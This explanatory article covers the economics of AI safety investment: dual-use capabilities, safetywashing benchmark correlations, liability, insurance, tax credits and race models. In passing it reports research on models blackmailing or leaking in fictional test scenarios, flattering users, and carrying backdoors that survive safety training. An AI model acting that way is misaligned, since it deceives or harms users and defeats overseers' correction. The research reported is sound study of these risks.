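# Why governments and companies fund or restrict AI capabilities that matter for safety

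## What counts as a safety-relevant capability, and how it is funded or restricted

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities make serious harm easier, some help people prevent it, and many do both. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most powerful models. They decide how much staff time and computing power each ability gets, and who may use it. Governments influence those decisions through funding, purchases, taxes and rules. Economists treat these decisions as a problem of incentives, because companies rarely receive all of the benefit from making a model safer or bear all of the harm from building a dangerous one.

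### Protective, hazardous and dual-use capabilities

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task that a system can perform, together with how well it performs it under given conditions. Experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on the report. A capability is safety-relevant if it noticeably raises or lowers the chance of serious harm. The effect has to be noticeable because almost any skill helps some criminals. Better translation, for example, makes fraud a little easier, but nobody proposes to control it like a weapon. The term also includes tools for studying AI.

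People use a protective capability mainly to prevent or detect harm. For example, a program might examine a model's internal workings and find a hidden trigger that would make the model misbehave. A hazardous capability makes serious harm easier, such as the ability to break into a hospital's computers without human help. A dual-use capability can serve either purpose, depending on who uses it and how. Advice on why a virology experiment failed is useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI model gave better advice of this kind than 94% of the experts.

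Finding software flaws is an example of why a capability cannot be labelled safety-relevant on the basis of the skill alone. A system that reports a weakness in a program can help a maintainer repair it or an intruder exploit it. In the final of a contest for AI security tools held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, plus some that they had not. New models have since raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. But a discovery helps defenders only when the repair reaches the machines that run the program, and an attacker needs just one machine that missed it. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical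 sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without a standard way to check their quality, a constraint that attackers do not face. Faster repairs, or limiting the tool to vetted organisations, can therefore change the net effect of flaw-finding without any change to the model.

Instruction-following fails the test for a protective capability because preventing harm is not its main use. People can more easily control a model that does what they ask, but customers also want this ability for its own sake, and an obedient model also obeys people with bad intentions. A narrower ability within it, refusing harmful requests while still serving legitimate ones, passes the test. Developers usually train a model to follow instructions by having people rate its answers and then adjusting it towards the answers they prefer. This training once seemed to make models less capable, because OpenAI's InstructGPT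 lost some performance on standard language tests, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. The effect appears to depend on model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews experiments in which the training reduced ability in models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but increased it in models of 13 and 52 billion. A company whose models improve in this way has reason to train them to follow instructions even if it never thinks about safety.

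Automated AI research is hard to classify as protective or dangerous because a system that can design and run experiments can search for hidden faults in models or for ways to make the next model more powerful. It speeds up whatever research the company already favours, so its effect on safety depends largely on how the company divides its computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes two ways this automation could cause harm even as it brings benefits sooner. Offensive capabilities could arrive before the safeguards against them, and AI could advance faster while human institutions keep their old pace. The mismatch with institutions could persist even if a company assigned half of its automated researchers to safety. Developers also use AI to test and oversee other AI already, as Casper and colleagues note, which makes it harder for people to verify the oversight.

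### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

If one capability can protect against another, it matters which comes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a policy on this in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a ban on a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying weapons could be fatal. People can still influence how fast each technology develops and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective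 gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them and so gain a lead over their enemies.

Current research agendas propose an AI version of this policy. Casper and colleagues call for cyber tools that favour defenders, faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure, and screening of commercial DNA orders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that defence would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction, and does not expect it to. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone. It is a weaker objection to spending additional money on defence rather than offence, which the same paper grants may avoid some risks.

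Bostrom's own list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because he thought it could help with other dangers and that its own dangers would have to be faced sooner or later. Many people who now cite differential development would instead put it first among the technologies to slow down. A funder who follows the principle therefore has to judge which technologies to promote and which to slow before paying for any of them.

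### When safety scores rise with general ability

Sorting safety-relevant capabilities from others is especially hard with AI models because many measures of safety improve simply as models get more capable. A stronger model makes fewer factual errors and misreads fewer requests, and its developer can present both as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common this is.

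The researchers collected the scores of 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the models differed most. A model's position along that direction became its capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. The researchers then ranked the same models on safety tests, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to look less safe. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

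| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
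| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biology part | −87.5% |

MT-Bench, a standard test of helpfulness in conversation, tracked general ability more closely than ordinary ability tests track each other. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the result depended on the formula. The correlation with accuracy was 20.1% by one measure but 95.5% by the Brier score, because the Brier score includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. They attributed this partly to public relations and partly to grant applications, since researchers who want safety funding have reason to describe ordinary capability research as safety work.

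The correlations may partly reflect safety spending, since the companies with the strongest models may also have done the most safety training. But safety training can hardly be the main cause, because the correlation on TruthfulQA was still 69.7% among base models, which have not gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The study suggests a rough rule for funders. If a property closely tracks capability, research that customers already pay for will probably produce it, so a grant for it adds little. Resistance to jailbreaks and the removal of weapons knowledge, however, need dedicated funding. A rising score also does not mean that total risk is falling, because a model that makes fewer factual mistakes also knows more about pathogens.

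Those models are now old. Later work also links safety scores to general capability, but the figures vary. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. One test has a model judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its correlation with general knowledge was +0.71 when the score counted both kinds of error, but +0.16 when it counted only the harmless records that the model correctly passed. In fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks. That correlation was −0.44 across 21 models but weakened to −0.16 across 40. Correlations from a couple of dozen models deserve caution, including those in *Safetywashing*.

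Studies comparing models within the same family disagree on whether larger models are safer. In Google's Gemma 3 family, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that unsafe answers rose from 6.2% in the smallest model to 14.5% in the largest, which often added an ethical warning but still supplied the harmful content. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that safety improved with size in the DeepSeek and Qwen 3 families, though it warned that excessive helpfulness can erode the gain. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger Gemini 2.5 model flattered users more than the smaller one, and that Gemini 3.0 reversed this pattern. If one generation of training can reverse the pattern, size alone does not determine whether a larger model behaves better or worse.

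AI models sometimes appear safer because they are better at their tasks. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models that planned tasks for robots and found that planning ability improved with model size about six times as fast as awareness of danger. The larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

Canale measured how much corrective training a fault needs as models grow. In one family of open models, a tenfold increase in size left the computing power needed to correct false answers roughly unchanged but about tripled the amount needed to correct risky attitudes. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, disappeared quickly when the trainers knew the trigger, but otherwise survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. Canale covers only small and medium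 models, with one training method per fault, and makes no claim about the most powerful systems. Still, the results fit the pattern described earlier, in which making larger models truthful takes little extra computing power and hidden faults persist unless somebody can find them.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by more than general improvement would predict. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues try to list which work a funder can separate from capability research. They class monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as separable, and reliability improvements and much technical alignment research as not separable. They also class tools for explaining a model's behaviour as separable, but warn that better understanding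 of models may enable riskier applications. Their list rests on judgement, which Ren and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what the measurements show.

### Ways to pay and ways to restrict

A company can put its own staff and computing power into safety research, testing and monitoring. Governments and charities can award grants for research that no customer would buy. Governments can also use procurement, either buying protective products or requiring protective features in systems they would buy anyway. Model credits give outside researchers free or cheap use of a company's models. Tax relief lowers a company's tax bill according to how much it spends on qualifying work, and the company chooses the projects.

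A developer can restrict a model by withholding it from everyone outside the company, or by offering selected access, which opens it only to vetted users such as security teams. Licensing requires official permission to develop, sell or use a system. Export controls limit which foreign buyers may receive chips, models or technical knowledge. Some arrangements fund defence and restrict access at once, as when a company gives security teams free use of a model it withholds from the public.

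### Who pays and who benefits

A baker in a row of shops is considering a sprinkler system that costs £10,000. Over its life, it would save the baker £6,000 in insurance and fire damage, and save the neighbours £9,000 because a fire in the bakery would spread. The neighbours' £9,000 is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision and is not included in the price. Appropriability is the share of the total benefit that the investor can keep, here £6,000 out of £15,000, or 40%. The baker does not install the sprinklers because he would lose £4,000, even though the row as a whole would gain.

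The lower risk of fire is a public good for the row because a neighbour who pays nothing benefits as much as one who contributes, without reducing the benefit to others. Suppose the town council offers the baker ten years of lower property tax in return for installing the sprinklers. Once they are installed, a later council may prefer to raise the tax after all, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The baker will trust the offer only if it comes with a commitment, such as a contract that a court will enforce.

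When somebody uses an AI model to make fake intimate images, the victim bears the harm rather than the developer, and Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure. When a company publishes a way to detect hidden faults, its rivals can use the method without paying. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety because the benefits spread widely while the costs stay with the company. They also point out that only the knowledge is a public good. The specialists and computing power that produce it are scarce, and a company cannot use them to build its next product while they are assigned to safety.

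## When safety pays for the company that provides it

The baker in the earlier example could keep 40% of the benefit from his sprinklers. An AI company can keep most of the benefit from some kinds of safety work and almost none from others. The share it keeps depends mainly on whom a failure would harm and whether those people can make the company pay for it.

### What customers will pay for

Safety earns a company money most directly by making its product more reliable. A firm that uses a model to answer tax questions loses money when the answers are wrong, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Fewer accidents also mean fewer refunds and less staff time spent on repairs. Safety work reduces legal exposure too, since a company may have to compensate a customer who gets bad legal advice from its chatbot. Even when nobody sues, buyers who hear about an accident may choose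 a rival.

These returns shrink when the victims are not customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents involving a company's product from other accidents, and argues that market forces already encourage companies to guard against the first kind. Buyers pay less for a product they think might hurt them. An engineered pandemic would also hurt some of an AI company's customers, but one customer's choice of chatbot hardly changes the chance of a pandemic, so customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent one. Protection against rare events is also hard to sell because buyers can't tell a company that prevented a catastrophe from one that was lucky.

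Reputation gives AI developers only a weak incentive to prevent accidents, because the damage would spread to other companies. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and expects it to harm the whole industry's reputation. Each developer has reason to worry only about its own share of that loss. Trout also expects founders of young, investor-backed companies to be overconfident about their own risks.

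*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel) estimates that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. It attributes the gap to risks that fall on society instead of the labs. The ratio alone does not prove that labs spend too little on safety, because nobody knows the right ratio. If this explanation for the gap is right, labs will neglect the work that protects outsiders.

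### Did seat belts sell?

Cars offer an older test of whether buyers pay for safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) contrasts Ford with Volvo. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign for its 1956 cars, gained no competitive edge and scaled the campaign back. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, let its competitors use the design, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. The Henry Ford museum's note on one of Ford's advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, also says that the campaign did not increase sales, and adds that many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

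*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a report for the US road safety agency, disputes that conclusion. Arbel's price is right, since Ford charged $25 for belts and crash padding together and $16 for the padding alone. But demand was higher than Ford expected. Ford said that one buyer in seven ordered belts, while another count put the share at 11.2%. The company needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Ford's share of the US market rose from 27.6% to 28.4% in a year when the industry's sales fell by about a quarter. Some critics believed that General Motors had pressed Ford to stop, fearing that talk of crashes would put people off cars altogether. The reasons are still in dispute, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022).

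Ronan's figures show that Ford's campaign was not the plain commercial failure Arbel describes, but they do not show that belts raised Ford's sales either. The gain in market share was small, and Ford's new advertisements dropped the safety theme as early as March 1956. Arbel's account of Volvo is harder to check because it gives no sales figures that separate the effect of the belt from everything else about the cars.

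Even by the most favourable count, six in seven buyers declined a cheap device that would have protected them and their passengers. A company selling protection for strangers should expect less demand.

### Who pays for safety when one company supplies many

Most people use AI through a product one company has built on another company's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines how much safety work each company will do. Tsoy considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The paper covers only everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risk.

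The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell, and the total amount on sale determines prices.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the last stage, because each company makes its choice knowing how the others will respond later.

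An agency's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/n^β, where n is the number of safety training examples behind its chatbot. The cost that would remain even with perfect training is a, which includes ordinary business costs. The extra cost from imperfect training is b/n^β, which equals b when there is one example and falls faster as examples are added if β is larger. If a is £20, b is £8 and β is 0.5, each unit costs £28 with one example, £20.80 with 100 and £20.08 with 10,000. Going from one example to 100 saves £7.20 per unit, and the next 9,900 examples save only another 72p.

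Both the provider's training and the agency's own training count towards n. Each of the agency's examples counts for more because it fits the agency's business better, but the provider's examples make all the agencies' chatbots safer at once.

An agency keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. That point sets its target for n, the total number of examples, and the agency supplies whatever the provider has not. When the provider supplies more examples, the agency supplies correspondingly fewer, so the total stays at the target unless the provider exceeds it on its own.

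Competition raises that target above the level that would earn the industry the most money. An agency that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but they add nothing to the industry's total. Under the formulas, with four agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost reduction is worth twice as much to the agency as to the industry.

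Tsoy compares competing agencies with a group that coordinates to maximise joint profit, but adding more competitors can reduce total safety training. Each agency then sells less, so it gains less from lowering its cost per sale and sets a lower target. The total can fall until there are so many agencies that the provider finds it worthwhile to do all the training itself. Separately, competition between the labs that build the models may lead them to favour speed, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

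The provider pays for safety work, but its customers get much of the benefit. Suppose some safety work costs the provider 10 and saves each of four customers 4. The total gain is 16, so the work is worth doing. But if the provider can capture only half of that gain through its fees, it receives 8 and does not invest.

The customers could solve this by paying more. If each paid 3 of the 4 it saves, the provider would receive 12 and everyone would be better off. They don't because each customer negotiates alone and would like the others to pay for work that benefits them all. The customers also negotiate after the provider has spent its money, so they have no reason to consider its costs. Economists call this second problem hold-up. A company invests too little because it expects the other side to demand a larger share once it has spent the money.

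In the example, the provider would invest if it captured more than 62.5% of the gain, or if it had six customers instead of four. Tsoy likewise finds that providers with more bargaining power or more customers do at least as much safety work, and usually more. Providers also invest more when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge per use, because per-use fees raise the customer's costs and reduce its sales.

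When a provider invests too little in safety, the agencies make up the difference as long as they are adding training of their own. The final product is then just as safe, but money is wasted because several agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once. The product is less safe when the provider would otherwise have exceeded the agencies' target.

Tsoy's results depend on accidents being frequent enough to measure and costing the agencies money. If an accident harms someone and the agency doesn't have to pay, the harm doesn't affect its decision. In an appendix, Tsoy adds such harm to the measure of welfare and finds that the best amount of safety work may go up or down. Each use of the model becomes safer, but cheaper use leads to more use, and some accidents remain however good the training is.

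### A weak rule can lower safety, and a strong one can help both companies

A regulator might respond by setting a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that the outcome depends on which companies the rule covers and how strict it is. In the paper's simplest game, a developer brings a model up to some level of safety, and a specialist firm then improves it for a particular use. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and the companies agree on how to divide it before either invests. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

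The table shows what happens in this game when the companies share revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25. The rule in the second row requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies already achieve together. Because the specialist must reach that level whatever the developer does, the developer can stop working on safety. The specialist can do all the work alone and still make a tiny profit. The final product ends up less safe than it would be without the rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in games of this kind, some range of weak rules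 on the specialist has this effect whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

In the third row, strict requirements on both companies double safety and raise both profits. The companies would like to reach this outcome without a regulator, but they cannot trust each other to do so. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the specialist earns most by stopping at 0.75 instead of continuing to 1. The developer would then make 0.125, less than it makes with no agreement, so it never starts. The rule acts as a commitment device by making the specialist's promise impossible to break, and both companies would pay to have it.

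Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation. But a firm may also want rules that burden its competitors more than itself, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

Weak rules can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the fact that Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and do not model competition and bargaining directly. The formulas show more exactly where the models differ. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a specialist that faces no rule adds a fixed improvement to whatever it receives from the developer. If the developer does less, the final product is worse and earns less, so the developer has a reason to keep working. A rule removes that reason by forcing the specialist to fill the gap.

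Even without a rule, each of Tsoy's agencies fills the gap by training its chatbot up to its own target. A legal minimum below that target changes nothing for the agencies, so it gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. A minimum above the target raises investment, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to give up the model.

A regulator therefore needs to know how the firms that build on a model respond when the developer supplies a less safe version than before. If they fix it at their own expense, a weak rule is useless but harmless. If they pass the fault on to their users, a weak rule that applies only to these firms could make matters worse, so the regulator also needs to set a requirement for the developer.

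### Liability and insurance

Liability raises the private return on safety by making a company pay for the harm it causes. In Tsoy's formula, larger fines for accidents increase b, and the companies respond with more safety training. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety stays the same because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Additional liability raises safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it acts more like a tax on using the model, and the companies may invest less because they sell less.

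The strongest objection to relying on liability is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, a problem lawyers call judgment-proofness. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, because a court can take no more than the whole company. Precautions that remove the risk for $300 million a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the developer, and higher damages would not change its decision. Trout adds that a company may expect the government to rescue it, which reduces its expected loss further.

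Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. If the same developer had to buy cover for $400 billion of harm to others, a fair premium would be about $400 million a year, whether or not anything went wrong. If the insurer could verify the $300 million precautions and lower the premium to reflect the reduced risk, the precautions would pay for themselves.

Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer bears part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by leaving some of the loss with the customer, charging riskier customers more, inspecting customers, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects these measures to add little protection against product accidents, where markets and liability already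 encourage care, and more against catastrophes that harm outsiders.

Ordinary policies usually exclude such catastrophes, so Trout does not expect this market to appear without government action. Trout proposes requiring only a few leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from one specialised insurer they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, because it would still bear the risk.

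The main difficulty is setting the premium. An insurer would have to price an event that has never happened, and hold enough money to pay if it did. Critics of regulation through insurance have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged clients to treat safety requirements as a formality or hide information. A developer with cheap cover and a lax insurer would have less reason to be careful than one with no insurance. Trout responds that the single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, and cites as precedent how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks.

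### Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit lowers the cost of safety work instead of raising the cost of accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, proposes a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security), and maintain a published policy for scaling up its models responsibly. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's US budget bill.

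In the example with four customers, a 25% credit would reduce the provider's cost from 10 to 7.5. The provider captures 8, so it would now invest. If the work protects outsiders and the provider captures only 1 of the 16, it would still lose 6.5 by investing. A credit at this rate mostly helps projects that were already close to profitable, and a government that wants research on rare catastrophes would have to pay for nearly all of it.

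The condition on past spending keeps taxpayers from rewarding companies that do nothing new, but it can also deny credit to companies that sustain an increase. If the credit covers only the increase, a company that raises its annual safety budget from $100 million to $120 million receives $5 million in the first year. In the second year the baseline is $120 million, so the company receives nothing for keeping up the higher spending. It could collect again by cutting the budget one year and restoring it the next. The duty to publish also takes away any advantage the company would have had from keeping its methods secret.

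Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose a tax credit for spending that auditors can verify. According to TaxProf Blog, it would cover staff training in secure design, research on making systems behave as intended, tests against malicious attacks, and tools for explaining a model's decisions. They also propose tax breaks for people who buy secure AI products, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programmes. Their precedent is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Arbel notes that the companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades.

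The comparison is weakest on what qualifies for a subsidy, because a regulator can count the patients with a rare disease but has no equally simple way to tell safety research from capability research. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to safety subsidies, and replies that labs already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense.

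That reply addresses only part of the problem, because a company can benefit without diverting any money. It can relabel work it was going to do anyway, such as making a model more truthful, as safety research and claim the credit. Audits can confirm that a company spent the money, but auditors would also have to judge whether it would have done the same work without the credit. A narrower list of qualifying work, such as searching for hidden triggers or testing whether safeguards can withstand attack, would make that judgement easier but would leave out some useful research.

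## How competition divides money between speed and safety

When a lab in a race moves staff and chips from its next model to safety, it pays for the safety work and also loses ground to its rivals. Economists have built several economic models of this choice, most of them about companies competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. These models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how much one lab's caution reduces the danger for everyone.

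### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and the race has a 20% risk of ending in catastrophe. The winner collects only if no catastrophe occurs, so each lab's expected prize is 50% of 80% of 100, or 40. If one lab moves resources from speed to safety, its chance of winning falls to 40% and the risk of catastrophe falls to 16%. If both do, each again has a 50% chance of winning and the risk falls to 12%. A catastrophe also causes each lab a private loss, L, such as the loss of its existing business.

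| What the labs do | Risk of catastrophe | This lab's expected payoff | If L is 100 | If L is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour speed | 20% | 40 − 0.20L | 20 | 0 |
| Only this lab shifts to safety | 16% | 33.6 − 0.16L | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Only the rival shifts to safety | 16% | 50.4 − 0.16L | 34.4 | 18.4 |
| Both shift to safety | 12% | 44 − 0.12L | 32 | 20 |

A lab that shifts alone lowers its expected prize by 6.4 and its expected loss by 4% of L. Since 4% of 160 is 6.4, the lab will not shift alone if L is below 160. If its rival has already shifted, following would lower its expected prize by the same 6.4, from 50.4 to 44, and its expected loss by the same 4% of L, so it still prefers speed. Yet if both shifted, each lab's expected prize would rise from 40 to 44 and its expected loss would fall. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the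 other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

If L is above 160, each lab shifts to safety without any agreement. But L includes only what the lab itself would lose, and a young company whose value lies mostly in the prize has little else to lose. Liability can raise L only up to what the company owns.

### Adding firms to the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, extend this choice to a market with any number of firms, each dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Investing in safety delays AGI but reduces the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm no matter which one caused it. The model tracks how soon AGI arrives and the conditional doom risk, which is the chance of catastrophe once somebody has built AGI.

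When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed and the conditional doom risk rises. Suppose that, as in a lottery, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. With two equal firms, one that becomes 10% faster raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With ten equal firms, the same speedup raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, a gain of about 9%. Making a victory safer is worth proportionally the same to a firm in either market, so firms in the more crowded market have more reason to favour speed.

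As more firms enter, each spends less on safety, and achieving AGI becomes more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size at which the expected value of achieving AGI falls below zero. Firms still race when the market is larger than this. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well race and hope to win.

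Suppose the risk is 20% however many labs take part, and L is 500. A lab with no rivals would not build AGI, because the expected prize is 80 and the expected loss is 100, for a net of −20. But if a rival is going ahead, a lab that quits still faces the expected loss of 100 and has no chance of the prize. Staying in gives it an expected prize of 40 and a net of −60, so both labs race to build AGI even though neither would build it alone.

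The model suggests having fewer firms as one remedy, but Polborn's earlier work complicates this. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analysed players whose activity threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, having two competitors instead of one creates the danger, but each further player makes the others less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can persist, so merging two careful labs would not restrain a careless third.

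*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that the effect of adding labs can depend on how a model counts danger. If total danger depends on the amount of research and not the number of labs, extra labs make each one race harder. If every new lab adds a fixed danger, each may devote less to research as the number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's numerical examples. The case for fewer firms therefore looks reasonable but not settled, and customers usually pay more when fewer companies compete. Even a single remaining lab would still ignore harm to outsiders.

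### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter anyone

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) centres on a model of racing at a loss in which the two players are states rather than companies. The model starts from the standard finance result that investors facing great uncertainty often do best to wait. Tan adds a risk that AGI ruins both states, whichever deploys it, and assumes that the state that comes second gets almost nothing.

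The argument is easiest to follow without the model's changes in value over time. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of the investment, p the chance of ruin and D the loss from ruin. A player who deploys first expects (1 − p)V − I − pD, and a player who lets the rival deploy first expects −pD. Both amounts include −pD, so the expected loss from ruin doesn't affect the choice between them. Deploying is better than letting the rival do it whenever V is greater than I/(1 − p), but it has a positive expected value only when V is greater than (I + pD)/(1 − p). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

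If the chance of ruin is 20%, the investment costs 10 and ruin costs 500, both players race at a loss when the prize is worth between 12.5 and 137.5. Increasing the cost of ruin to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 262.5 but doesn't change the lower limit. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither player and only widens the range in which both race at a loss. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they leave the winner's prize intact.

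Tan proposes sharing the prize or penalizing only the player who deploys. If AGI is worth 100 in this simplified version, the private penalty for ruin would have to exceed 350 before waiting became attractive, which is more than a company worth 100 could pay. A later version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), answers the objection that nobody would be left to sue. It argues that well-designed liability can deter even a developer whose failure might kill everyone, because the developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, and the same fault could cause either outcome. The developer still needs enough assets to make the penalty matter.

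The loss cancels only if waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. In the two-lab example, a lab that shifts to safety cuts the risk by four percentage points, so the loss does not cancel and a large enough L changes the lab's decision. Some lab leaders believe that the risk depends on who wins, but take this as a reason to race. According to Tan, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have justified racing on the grounds that their own company would be a safer winner. All of them speed up, although at most one of their companies can be the safest.

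### Cheaper computing power can help or hurt

Governments can affect the race by making chips more expensive or by giving labs more of them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when each policy makes a disaster less likely. In their model, each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning the prize equals its share of the labs' total performance. If a disaster occurs, no lab receives the prize and every lab suffers a loss.

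The model uses two formulas:

- performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B set the general productivity of each kind of work, while α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises.

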